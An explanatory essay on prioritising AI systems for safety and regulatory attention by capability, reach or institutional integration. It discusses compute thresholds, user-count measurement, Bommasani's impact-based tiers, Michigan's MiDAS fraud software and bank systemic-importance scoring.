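# Deployment reach and societal integration as criteria for AI safety attention

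## The question of which AI systems deserve attention first

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field have too little time, funding and legal power to examine every AI system, so they have to rank the systems. Much of the field ranks them by what they can do. Some people think it would be better to rank them by how many people use them, or by how badly institutions would cope without them.

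People who agree on every fact about a group of AI systems could still disagree about which deserves attention first, as three simplified cases show. A laboratory has a very capable model that a few hundred of its own researchers use. A social media company runs a modest ranking algorithm that orders what a billion people read. A welfare office runs a simple scoring program, little more than a weighted checklist, and pays or refuses claims according to the score. If the criterion is capability, the laboratory's model comes first and the scoring program last. If it is the number of people who see the output, the ranking algorithm comes first by a wide margin. If it is how much would stop working if the system failed overnight, the scoring program has a good case for first place, because claimants need the money and the office may have no other way to process claims.

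### The terms

Attention here means the limited research effort, funding, testing and regulatory scrutiny that must be divided among AI systems. In August 2026, the European Union gained powers to demand access to the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Evaluating one model leaves them less time for others.

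Capability is what a system can do. A model that can find security holes in software has that capability once its training ends, even if nobody uses it. Reach is how many people or organisations use a system or see its outputs, and how much. A feed that people scroll for an hour a day has more reach than one that the same people scroll for a minute. Integration is how much institutions and services depend on a system to work. Reach and integration often go together, but not always. A popular photo filter has a great deal of reach and almost no integration, while the welfare program affects only the claimants of one country, but the office cannot easily do without it.

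Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its users, its developers or society want it to pursue. A feed optimized for clicks when its readers want to be informed is a small alignment failure, and it requires no advanced abilities. The control problem is how to keep AI systems correctable by people, even when the systems are more capable than people. It would arise, for example, if an AI system built its own successors faster than anyone could check them. Writing about this case in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, says that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". People who worry mainly about control will tend to look at the most capable systems, while those who worry about alignment in the wider sense can also find cases in software that has been running for years.

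### How a recommender system ranks items

A recommender system, software that selects and orders items for a user from a large pool, can reach a billion readers. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a synthesis that draws on the experience of engineers at large platforms, describes the common design. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, deliberately rough step called candidate generation narrows a pool of possibly billions of items to between a few hundred and a few thousand that might suit the user at that moment. A ranking model then scores each candidate, typically by predicting how the user will react to it, and the system puts the highest-scoring items at the top. Many systems then compare the items with one another to keep the feed from filling up with posts on the same topic.

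The social network X has published much of its code, which makes its feed a convenient example. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished feed to its inputs. Some 1,700 posts enter as candidates, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. A filter drops anything older than 48 hours. For each remaining post a model estimates 15 probabilities: that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The post's base score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, and X (2026) gives the same formula in the notes to a later release of its code:

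score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones, so a post that would probably annoy the user sinks.

The weights matter as much as the predictions. X does not include its current weights in the published code, but Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis of the 2023 release in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose those are the only two actions and a like is worth 1. A user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 20% chance of liking post B and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. Post A scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 and post B scores 0.20 + 0.054 = 0.254. Post A ranks higher even though the user is twice as likely to like post B.

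The clicks, likes, replies and viewing time in that formula are together called engagement. Companies train recommenders to increase engagement because they take it as a sign of value, and the 2022 synthesis defines it as behaviour "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. That correlation can fail because, as Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, a user might reply to an item out of anger or watch addictive videos out of temptation. If the 1% chance of a reply to post A is the chance of an angry reply, the formula gives post A the same score and still ranks it higher. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that clicks and views, especially in high volume, disproportionately record fast emotional reactions, so a model trained on them learns what people react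 to more than what they would choose on reflection.

Social media recommendation algorithms are becoming more capable. X now ranks posts with a model whose design it adapted from Grok-1, a large language model, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on plans to merge large language models with the recommenders behind Facebook and Instagram. A single system can therefore score high on both capability and reach. The two criteria lead to the most different priorities for systems that score high on one and low on the other.

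### What a compute threshold is

Capability is hard to measure directly, and lawmakers have mostly used compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. A compute threshold applies this rule to training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

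*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that a training run of 10²² operations would take about a week on 16 H100s (powerful AI chips). The EU's AI Act sets its threshold a thousand times higher, at 10²⁵, which would take the same chips about nineteen years. A United States executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the EU's threshold is in force and the American order is not. The two thresholds had different aims. When *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) compared them, the most advanced models had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, so the EU's rule covered those models while the American one would cover only their successors.

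Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, there are reasonably authoritative methods for counting it, and data centre operators may be able to check the figure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, considers it a useful proxy for capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capability is itself an imperfect proxy for risk and that compute is an even less direct one.

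Changes in how companies build models are also weakening the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists methods that improve models but that existing rules often don't count, such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Developers can also shift computation from training to use. According to figures in *Beyond Training*, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) cited Kaplan's article for the figure that Anthropic's leading models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and considered it bad news for any treaty that depends on verifying compute. The American order would not have covered most of those models had it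 remained in force.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A unit of 36 people would then have between three and nine models per person. It would need another way to decide where to start, because a model's compute does not indicate whether it has ten users or a hundred million.

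### What regulators should scrutinise and what researchers should study

The question of which AI systems deserve attention can mean which systems regulators should scrutinise or which systems alignment researchers should study. People often answer both questions with the same argument.

A regulator deciding who must carry legal duties needs a criterion that outsiders can check and that gives an answer in time. Bommasani and colleagues sort the options into four kinds: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the resources used to build the model, including compute; the model's results on tests; and its impact, including the number of users and the type of use. They recommend choosing by purpose. If the aim is to stop people misusing a dangerous ability, the regulator should use tests for that ability. If the aim is to prevent large-scale disruption from wide adoption,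 it should use impact. The choice also affects when the regulator can act, because a developer knows its compute before training, its test results after training, and its impact only once people are using the model, when it is too late for any rule about how to train it.

The welfare office's program would qualify on impact and probably on no other criterion. Bommasani and colleagues name benefits decisions, along with hiring, as high-stakes uses that a regulator might look for. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a rule based solely on compute may overlook small systems that critical infrastructure depends on and include compute-heavy models with little role in society. The scoring program and the laboratory's model differ in much the same way. A regulator can, however, keep more than one list. The European Parliament research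 service's briefing on the *AI Act* timeline describes a law that sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, which can perform many distinct tasks, by their capabilities.

A researcher choosing a system to study must also consider whether the problem is unsolved, whether anyone would act on a solution, and whether the lessons would carry over to other systems. The scoring program might urgently need an auditor and a lawyer but offer an alignment researcher nothing new. If it really is a weighted checklist, anyone with access can read the weights, and changing them is a decision for the welfare office. The ranking algorithm offers more, because how to write down what people want in a form that software can optimise is an open problem well beyond social media. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), which treats recommenders as a subject for alignment, describes how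 companies build values into them by choosing an outcome they care about, devising a metric for it, and adjusting the ranking to suit the metric. The laboratory's model has only a few hundred users, but that matters little to a researcher, who may study it because widely used models could show the same faults a year or two later.

A feed's audience of a billion people is a direct reason to give inspectors powers over it, but only an indirect reason to make it a subject of doctoral research.

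### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that reach or integration should replace capability as the basis for priority. An inspector or funder who accepted it would begin with the ranking algorithm and the scoring program, and would turn to the laboratory's model only when many people or institutions had started to rely on it. The weak claim is that reach and integration should count alongside capability. The laboratory's model then stays near the top of the list, and the other two systems move up to join it. How far they move depends on how much weight each criterion gets, which the weak claim doesn't specify, so two people can both accept it and still disagree about most cases.

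Among arguments addressed to regulators, Bommasani's 2023 essay *Drawing Lines* comes closest to the strong claim. Bommasani prefers demonstrated impact to every other basis for sorting models, though he leaves room for mixed criteria. In 2019 and 2020, writers urged alignment researchers to work on recommender systems. *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, from the newsletter AI Snake Oil, gives the reasoning behind such appeals. It asks which type of AI most shapes people's experience online and answers, "Probably recommendation algorithms".

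The weak claim has more explicit support. Bommasani and colleagues would allow compute as an easy first filter but never as the only test. Hacker and colleagues want to widen the legal concept of systemic risk so that less advanced models can also qualify, but they still accept compute as a legitimate way to limit which companies carry the heaviest duties. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) surveys the dispute and describes the trade-off both groups face: regulators can measure compute reliably, but it may be a poor proxy for risk, while data on actual use may track risk well but be hard to collect.

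Some people argue that capability should matter more than reach and integration in deciding which AI systems get attention first. The draft treaty on superintelligence illustrates their reasoning. According to its commentary, limits would preferably be based on "the capabilities of the trained system", but the treaty uses compute as the available proxy. The limits apply during training, before a model has any reach or integration.

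## Reach and how it is counted

A count of reach depends on who counts as a user, over what period, and whether people who only see a system's output are included. In February 2026, OpenAI published three counts for its chatbot ChatGPT, which Search Engine Land reported together: more than 900 million weekly active users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. The largest is about a hundred times the smallest, yet each could reasonably be given as the number of people who use ChatGPT.

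### Accounts, active users and time

The loosest measure of reach is the number of registered accounts, which includes people who signed up and never came back. According to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), Meta's chief executive told analysts in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal AI agent.

An active-user count leaves out dormant accounts by requiring some activity within a day, a week or a month, and the choice of period can change the result severalfold. Suppose 100 people use an app every day and another 900 use it once a month, spread evenly over 30 days. The app has 130 active users on a typical day, 310 in a typical week and 1,000 in the month, so a company that wants to look large will publish the monthly figure.

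The latest figures for the largest products variously count daily, weekly and monthly users. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily active users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly active users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to OpenAI figures from a press briefing, which the Chinese outlet DoNews relayed in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* in December. Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly active users, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Weekly users also count as monthly users, so ChatGPT's monthly count must be at least 1.2 billion and is probably a good deal higher, which would make its lead over Gemini larger than the difference between the two published numbers. It is hard to tell how much larger, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave no figure for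 daily use in its results.

Meta's number is on the strictest basis and is still three times ChatGPT's. It covers Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp together, and people use Messenger and WhatsApp mainly for private messages. The total therefore includes people who only write to their family, counted the same as people who scroll through Instagram all evening.

Counting hours of use would distinguish those two people. Time is a better measure than a head count for harms that build up with exposure, but a poor one for harms that a single bad answer can cause. Someone may spend twenty seconds asking a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together and act on the reply, while someone who watches several hours of music videos may not be affected at all.

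Counting requests has the same weakness, and the count also depends on how a request is defined. OpenAI's Adam Fry said in an interview that ChatGPT's volume of search-like queries was roughly a fifth of Google's (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company counts each question that makes ChatGPT search the web. A question that the model answers from its training would not count, however much the user relies on the answer. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison with Google, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

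### Market share and absolute numbers

A product's market share can fall while its number of users grows. Rijo cites figures from the measurement firm Comscore showing that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026. Over roughly the same months, ChatGPT's users worldwide rose from 900 million to more than a billion, which BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported at the end of July. The number of users is the better guide to how many people a fault would affect, while share is more useful for judging whether users have alternatives.

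A share also depends on its denominator, and measurement firms choose different ones. Fortune (2026) reported data from Apptopia, an app analytics company, that put ChatGPT at 45.3% of the app market early in 2026, while Comscore put its share of American prompts at 70% in the same period. Someone who has two chatbot apps but sends nearly every question to one would count equally toward both in a tally of app users, but almost entirely toward one in a tally of prompts.

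### People who never chose the system

Some of the people a system affects most are not its users. A welfare office might have 40 caseworkers who log in to its scoring program and 300,000 claimants whose payments depend on the score. Counting users gives 40, and counting business customers gives one. A developer can easily count its customers because it bills them, but that count doesn't show what each customer does with the system. The useful count here is the number of people the office makes decisions about, which the office knows but the developer may not.

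When a company switches a feature on for everybody, many people become users without choosing to. Google, for example, shows AI-written summaries in its search results. In October 2025, DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimated that well over a billion people, perhaps 1.5 billion, used standalone AI tools each month, while Google's summaries already reached more than 2 billion. Presumably some people read only the summary, while others scrolled past it to the links. Both groups count towards reach because they saw the output, but the second group saw very little of it.

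Such features should still count even though people barely notice them. Someone glancing at the top of a search page may be less likely than a chatbot user to realize that a machine wrote the answer and to think of checking it. How often people read a summary and then open none of the pages beneath it would be a more informative measure than monthly users, and Google could estimate it from its own records.

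The number of users is becoming less informative. Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* reports that AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature, had passed a billion monthly users by July 2026. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes AI Mode, the summaries and traditional search as merging into one product. Once they have merged, everyone who uses Google's search will count as a user of its AI search.

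### Agents with few human users

AI agents carry out tasks such as sending email or making purchases, often with little supervision. Suppose the 30 people at a firm use agents to write to 200,000 suppliers and job applicants a month. A count of users would include the 30 people at the firm but leave out the 200,000 recipients, many of whom may not know that they are dealing with software.

Developers can measure this kind of use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Rijo reports that Alphabet's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through the interfaces that let other software call them, up from 7 billion a year earlier. That figure covers all sorts of software, including agents. The Gemini app's monthly users rose by 54% over the same year, so counting users alone would have missed most of the growth.

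Token counts are a poor measure of how many people a model reaches. A model that reasons for ten pages before it answers uses far more tokens than one that replies at once, and the person asking may get the same answer. For agents, a better measure would be the number of actions that affect outsiders, such as messages sent, purchases completed or changes made to shared code.

### Bommasani's case for sorting models by impact

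Regulators need a rule that works across all these cases. In his 2023 essay *Drawing Lines*, Bommasani asks how governments should divide foundation models (roughly what the EU calls general-purpose models) into tiers with lighter or heavier duties. He weighs the four bases for these tiers that the California report later took up: developer, resources, model and impact.

He rejects the developer's size outright as a criterion. OpenAI and Anthropic were still startups when their models were already among the most influential in the world, and a size criterion might bring needless scrutiny to a large company that builds a narrow model for a small part of its business.

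On resources, Bommasani grants that compute has practical advantages but doubts that it tracks what matters. Compute predicts how well a language model guesses the next word, but nobody had shown that it predicts results on risk tests, let alone effects on society, which depend heavily on how the developer distributes the model. Different kinds of model also need very different amounts of compute. A threshold high enough to single out the leading language models would probably miss every image generator, including Stable Diffusion, which Bommasani links to the problem of AI-generated pornography. Lowering the threshold to include Stable Diffusion would also bring in many language models.

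He calls tests of the model itself promising but immature. He had helped design HELM, a well-known set of such tests, so his 2023 judgement was partly about his own work.

He argues that impact is the reason to scrutinise a model, so the tiers should follow it as directly as possible. He treats the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent because it reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

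Bommasani concedes that impact comes too late to guide rules on training, and that developers would struggle to plan for duties that depend on it. He suggests a grace period, which would help developers but not regulators. He still considers measurement the main problem. That ranking is open to question, because better statistics could eventually solve the measurement problem but not the timing problem.

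Bommasani thought reach was difficult to measure because the public generally doesn't use foundation models directly, so there are no users to count. This was truer in 2023 than it is now that ChatGPT and the Gemini app each have more than a billion users, but it still holds for models inside other companies' products. For these he offered two substitutes. A regulator could count the applications that depend on a model, although some applications matter far more than others. Or it could add up the users of all those applications, which would give someone learning a language on Duolingo the same weight as someone using GPT-4 at the bank Morgan Stanley. He thought either might be good enough, since a platform's user count is also an imperfect measure of impact.

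### One model counted three ways

Bommasani also wants anyone who proposes a rule for tiers to work out which companies would fall into each tier today. This is hard for a rule based on the number of users, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a developer offers one model in three ways. The developer has its own app, with 50 million monthly users. It sells access through a programming interface to 2,000 firms, whose separate user figures add up to 120 million. It has also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy, and it has recorded 400,000 downloads.

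Suppose someone could see exactly who uses what. The firms' 120 million users would turn out to be 70 million different people, because many use several of the firms' products, and 30 million of those people also use the developer's app. Downloaded copies serve 60 million people, 20 million of whom also use the app or one of the firms' products.

| Counting rule | Calculation (millions) | Reach |
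|---|---|---|
| Users of the developer's own app | 50 | 50 million |
| Users of every known application, added up | 50 + 120 | 170 million |
| Different people served by any copy | (50 + 70 − 30) + (60 − 20) | 130 million |

If the law set a threshold at 100 million, the model would fall below it by the first rule and above it by the other two. Adding up the known applications comes closer to the true number than counting the app alone, but only because two errors partly cancel. The total of 170 million includes 80 million repeat entries and omits 40 million people who use only downloaded copies. If the products had shared fewer users, or more people had used only downloaded copies, the total could have been too low.

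The number of downloads is little help in estimating how many people use a model. One copy may sit unused on a student's laptop while another runs a service for ten million people, and people can pass copies on without leaving a record. The developer could also lower its count of users by closing the programming interface and telling the 2,000 firms to download the weights instead. The same people would keep using the same model, but the sum across known applications would drop from 170 million to 50 million.

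A survey could remove most of the double counting by asking a sample of people which products they use. But few people know which model a product runs on, so the surveyors would still need a list matching products to models.

### Finding out which products depend on a model

Bommasani proposed a way to build part of that list. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the European Parliament wanted a public database in which companies would register foundation models and high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring. He recommended also requiring anyone who registers a high-risk system to declare the foundation models it depends on. A regulator could then count the high-risk systems built on each model, or the high-risk areas those systems cover.

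The proposal would also work for downloaded weights, because the firm using the model makes the declaration. A follow-up from Stanford CRFM, the research centre where Bommasani worked, compares it to scientific citation. Researchers cannot see who uses their papers, but later papers cite the ones they rely on, so Google Scholar can count the citations. Bommasani admits that the method would leave out every system the law does not class as high-risk. A chatbot for casual conversation with 100 million users might add nothing to its model's total.

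The follow-up lists seven possible proxies for impact and considers who could supply each. Developers should already know how many customers pay them. Declarations would reveal the number of high-risk systems and the high-risk areas they cover, as well as how many people use them if user figures were included. Counting all applications, all their users or all queries to the model would require either developers and distributors to cooperate or regulators to actively monitor the market. Stanford CRFM did not propose a numerical threshold for heavier duties, partly because so little was known about the impact of existing models.

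Researchers from the same centre had already tried to assemble a list from public information. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) maps datasets, models and applications, linking each to whatever it depends on. One chain runs from the GPT-4 API to Microsoft 365 Copilot to Microsoft Word, so a person writing a letter in Word can be two steps removed from the model.

In March 2023 the map held 128 models and 70 applications. The version that Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2024) described held 359 models and 97 applications, so the number of models had nearly tripled while applications had grown by less than 40%. The map is a selection, so the difference partly reflects what the team chose to include, but applications were also harder to trace. Developers often announce models in research papers, whereas the team had to rely on press releases and news coverage to find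 applications, and many companies advertised generative AI without naming the model behind it.

Despite the gaps, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority used the map as its main way of monitoring the market. A fuller record would help with repairs as well as ranking. The paper cites the car industry, where investigators can trace a defect in several manufacturers' cars to a shared part, and established procedures then require a recall. According to the paper, it is uncertain whether anyone would even warn the companies that had built on a faulty dataset or model.

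### Impact thresholds in the California report

Bommasani was a lead writer of the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which does not rank impact above the other bases for thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on observed impact and those based on risk tests "promising", but add that both have practical problems. Their example of an impact threshold is the number of commercial users, which could identify models on which so many businesses depend that a failure might spread widely. The EU's AI Act already allows its regulator to consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

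Bommasani and colleagues warn that progress may stall if the people involved dispute how to measure a quantity, and they could easily disagree about who counts as a "user". Developers also may not know how widely their models are used downstream, especially when they have published the weights. Governments would then have to monitor the market by other means, and Bommasani and colleagues encourage them to develop the infrastructure for it.

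Outsiders must also be able to check the count. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them. This led to "widespread null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they had broken the rules or were exempt. A threshold based on reach could fail in the same way, because the user figures for ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's apps all come from the companies themselves. Meta and Alphabet have some incentive to be accurate, since their shareholders can sue over misleading figures, but they still choose what to count and which figures to release. Outside measurement firms are not yet an adequate check. Comscore, for example, did not disclose the size of its panels or the margins of error for its estimates of ChatGPT's and Gemini's shares. A regulator enforcing a reach threshold would therefore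 probably need the power to audit the companies' own records.

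## Integration into institutions and critical services

Even an accurate user count doesn't measure how well people would manage without a system. Users of a popular photo filter would soon find another if it disappeared, but thousands of people could lose the income they live on if a government's fraud-detection program went wrong.

### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began handling unemployment claims with software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) traces the decision to the recession. The state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and an audit had found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency wanted software to settle as much of each claim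 as possible without staff.

MiDAS was simple software. According to the 2023 appeals court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw, it identified fraud using logic trees, chains of fixed if-then rules. When it flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led to a finding of fraud. The claimant then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final, after which the state could demand the money back with penalties and take it from wages and tax refunds. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that the agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 had run from start to finish without human review.

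*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own review of 62,784 fraud determinations that people had not appealed. The software alone had decided 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85% of those. In the other 22,589, the software had opened the case and passed it to an investigator, and reviewers reversed 44%. In total, reviewers reversed about 44,000 determinations.

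For cases the software decided alone, 85% is a better estimate of the error rate than the 93% given in many accounts, which comes from an earlier review that had covered only 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The rate also depends on what counts as an error. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They may have owed some money back, but not a fraud penalty. In other cases, an employer had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that the claimant had not earned them in the weeks of the claim. For example, if someone earned $6,000 in January and lost the job in February, the quarterly total could make it look as if they were working while claiming benefits. The agency was facing a lawsuit when it gave this account and had reason to play down its mistakes.

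Carr describes claimants who lost their homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt or still fail credit checks. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants.

### What integration consists of

Integration has several parts, and a system can score high on one and low on another. The most obvious is the criticality of the function, meaning what harm a failure causes and how soon people feel it. Unemployment benefits are critical because people without wages may need the money within weeks. Assessing criticality requires knowing how the software is used, because the same language model might draft one hospital's newsletter and sort another's emergency calls.

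Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply users could replace a system if it failed or was withdrawn. In Michigan, it varied between parts of MiDAS. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions, the system's most harmful function and one of the easiest to remove, in August 2015. It kept using the rest, which took another eleven years to replace. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022) gave a projected cost of more than $78 million over ten years and an expected date of 2025 for full operation. The new system fully launched on 9 November 2026, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). Even this planned changeover involved downtime, and the agency warned that some workers might receive notices about late paperwork as a result. A regulator who considered only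 whether the state could do without MiDAS as a whole would have missed how easily the fraud decisions could be removed.

A person who uses a chatbot to plan meals can switch to a competitor in a minute. A company that has tested its customer service on one model, written instructions around that model's quirks and connected the model to its records would need longer, even if an equally good one were available. A model's substitutability therefore depends on how deeply the user has integrated it as well as on what alternatives exist.

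A third part is the number of other systems and institutions that depend on this one, directly or through intermediaries. A map like *Ecosystem Graphs* can help count them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that policymakers look for hubs, the entries on which many others depend, and check their security and safety. The count has to include every indirect dependent, because a model with two direct customers may support thousands of employers if one of those customers is a payroll company. *Ecosystem Graphs* uses the term "dark matter" for datasets and models that must exist but about which nobody has published anything, and one of these could be a hub.

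MiDAS would barely have appeared on such a map because it served one agency in one state. Connections indicate how far a failure could spread but little about how bad it would be in each place.

The last part is whether a person can still overrule the output. Michigan's claimants had strong formal protections. They could ask the agency for a redetermination, go to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, appeal to a commission and finally go to court. But the agency's figures imply that only about 7% of fraud cases from the period were resolved through appeals. Carr adds that when plaintiffs challenged the findings, lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for those findings.

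Even when an investigator had handled the case, reviewers reversed 44% of findings. That is about half the rate for cases the software decided alone, but still a very high error rate. The comparison is loose because the software may have passed different kinds of cases to investigators.

An inspector could measure this part of integration by how often staff change the system's output. But staff who change one decision in a thousand may have excellent software, or may have stopped checking it. To find out which, the inspector could have staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output, then compare their decisions with it. If staff often disagree with the software when they can't see its output, and almost never when they can, their power to overrule it is mostly nominal.

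### How finance measures dependence

Bank supervisors have measured something similar for over a decade. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, scores large banks by how much damage their failure would do to the world's financial system. The score doesn't depend on how likely a bank is to fail, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same business get the same score.

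The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* scores banks on five categories, each worth 20% of the total score: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity. Each category has one to four indicators. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000, which gives a score in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives total exposures of €112,282 billion for the end of 2024, so a bank with exposures of €1,123 billion has 1% of the total and scores 100 for size.

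Suppose this bank is moderately important in most respects but provides many services to others. It holds 24% of the assets in custody (those that clients leave with banks for safekeeping), makes 9% of payments, and does 3% each of underwriting and trading. In the substitutability category, custody and payments each count twice as much as underwriting or trading, so the bank's share is (2 × 24 + 2 × 9 + 3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 12%.

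| Category | What the indicators cover | Bank's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 1% | 100 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 1% | 100 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities within the financial system, securities outstanding | 2% | 200 |
| Substitutability | Custody, payments, underwriting, trading | 12% | 500 (capped from 1,200) |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | 1% | 100 |

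The average is (100 + 100 + 200 + 500 + 100) ÷ 5 = 200. The cut-off is 130, so the bank counts as systemically important and must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. A bank with a 1% share in every category would score 100 and fall below the cut-off. Most of this bank's higher score comes from its custody and payments work.

Without the cap on substitutability, the same bank would score 340 and its extra capital would double to 2%. The Committee introduced the cap because it found in 2013 that the category was affecting the scores of banks dominant in payments, custody and underwriting more than it had intended. *JPM stands alone as substitutability cap reins in G-Sib score* reports that the cap has kept JP Morgan out of the highest surcharge group for twelve years in a row. The formula depends on human judgment about how much being irreplaceable should count, and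 that judgment has changed. The resulting list is short, with 29 banks in 2026, according to Yicai's *2026年全球系统重要性银行名单出炉 我国五大银行分组保持不变* (2026).

The EU has extended the idea from banks to the technology companies they rely on. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors can designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector, which puts it under the direct oversight of a European financial authority. They consider how a large-scale failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace, including the difficulty of moving data elsewhere. The criteria do not include whether anyone can overrule the supplier's software. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses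 of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea AI regulators could borrow is to assess impact separately from likelihood. AI developers often answer questions about risk by describing their safeguards, which mainly affect how likely a failure is. A regulator could accept that the safeguards are excellent and still give the system high priority because so much would go wrong if they failed.

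Finance also shows the value of compulsory disclosure. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish their indicators, and the Committee publishes the totals, so outsiders can recalculate a bank's score. Supervisors can add a bank that scores below the cut-off, to cover cases the formula misses, though the Committee expects them to do this rarely.

The formula itself would be hard to copy. Every Basel indicator is an amount of money, and there is no common unit for adding a hospital's dependence on a model to a bank's. Hacker and colleagues point out that finance has relatively well-defined capital rules, while AI systems often have opaque components and their outputs can feed back into their inputs. Basel scores are also relative, so if every institution became twice as dependent on AI, each provider's share and score would stay the same. A regulator worried about society's overall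 dependence would also need an absolute measure.

Failures can also be harder to notice in AI than in banking. When a bank fails, everyone soon knows, but MiDAS kept running the whole time it was producing false findings, so a check for outages would have shown it working. The EU's rules for technology suppliers fit AI better than the bank scores do because they deal with operational failures, but they too are easier to apply to a service that stops than to one that keeps giving wrong answers. Capital is also a less complete remedy for AI failures. Extra capital lets a bank absorb its own losses, but a software company with plenty of capital could compensate claimants without being able to give back the years they spent without a home. For AI, the nearest equivalents of capital are probably a tested way of doing the job without the system and enough trained staff to do it.

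### Four levels of systemic risk

The concept of systemic risk and the methods for measuring it come from finance. One definition Hacker and colleagues draw on is the risk that an entire system, rather than just its parts, breaks down. They sort the ways AI could cause such a breakdown into four levels.

At the single-model level, many products depend on one model, so a fault in that model affects them all. A biased language model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. At the multi-model level, separate models fail together, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. If several banks' trading models react to bad news in the same way, the banks may all sell at once and deepen the fall in prices.

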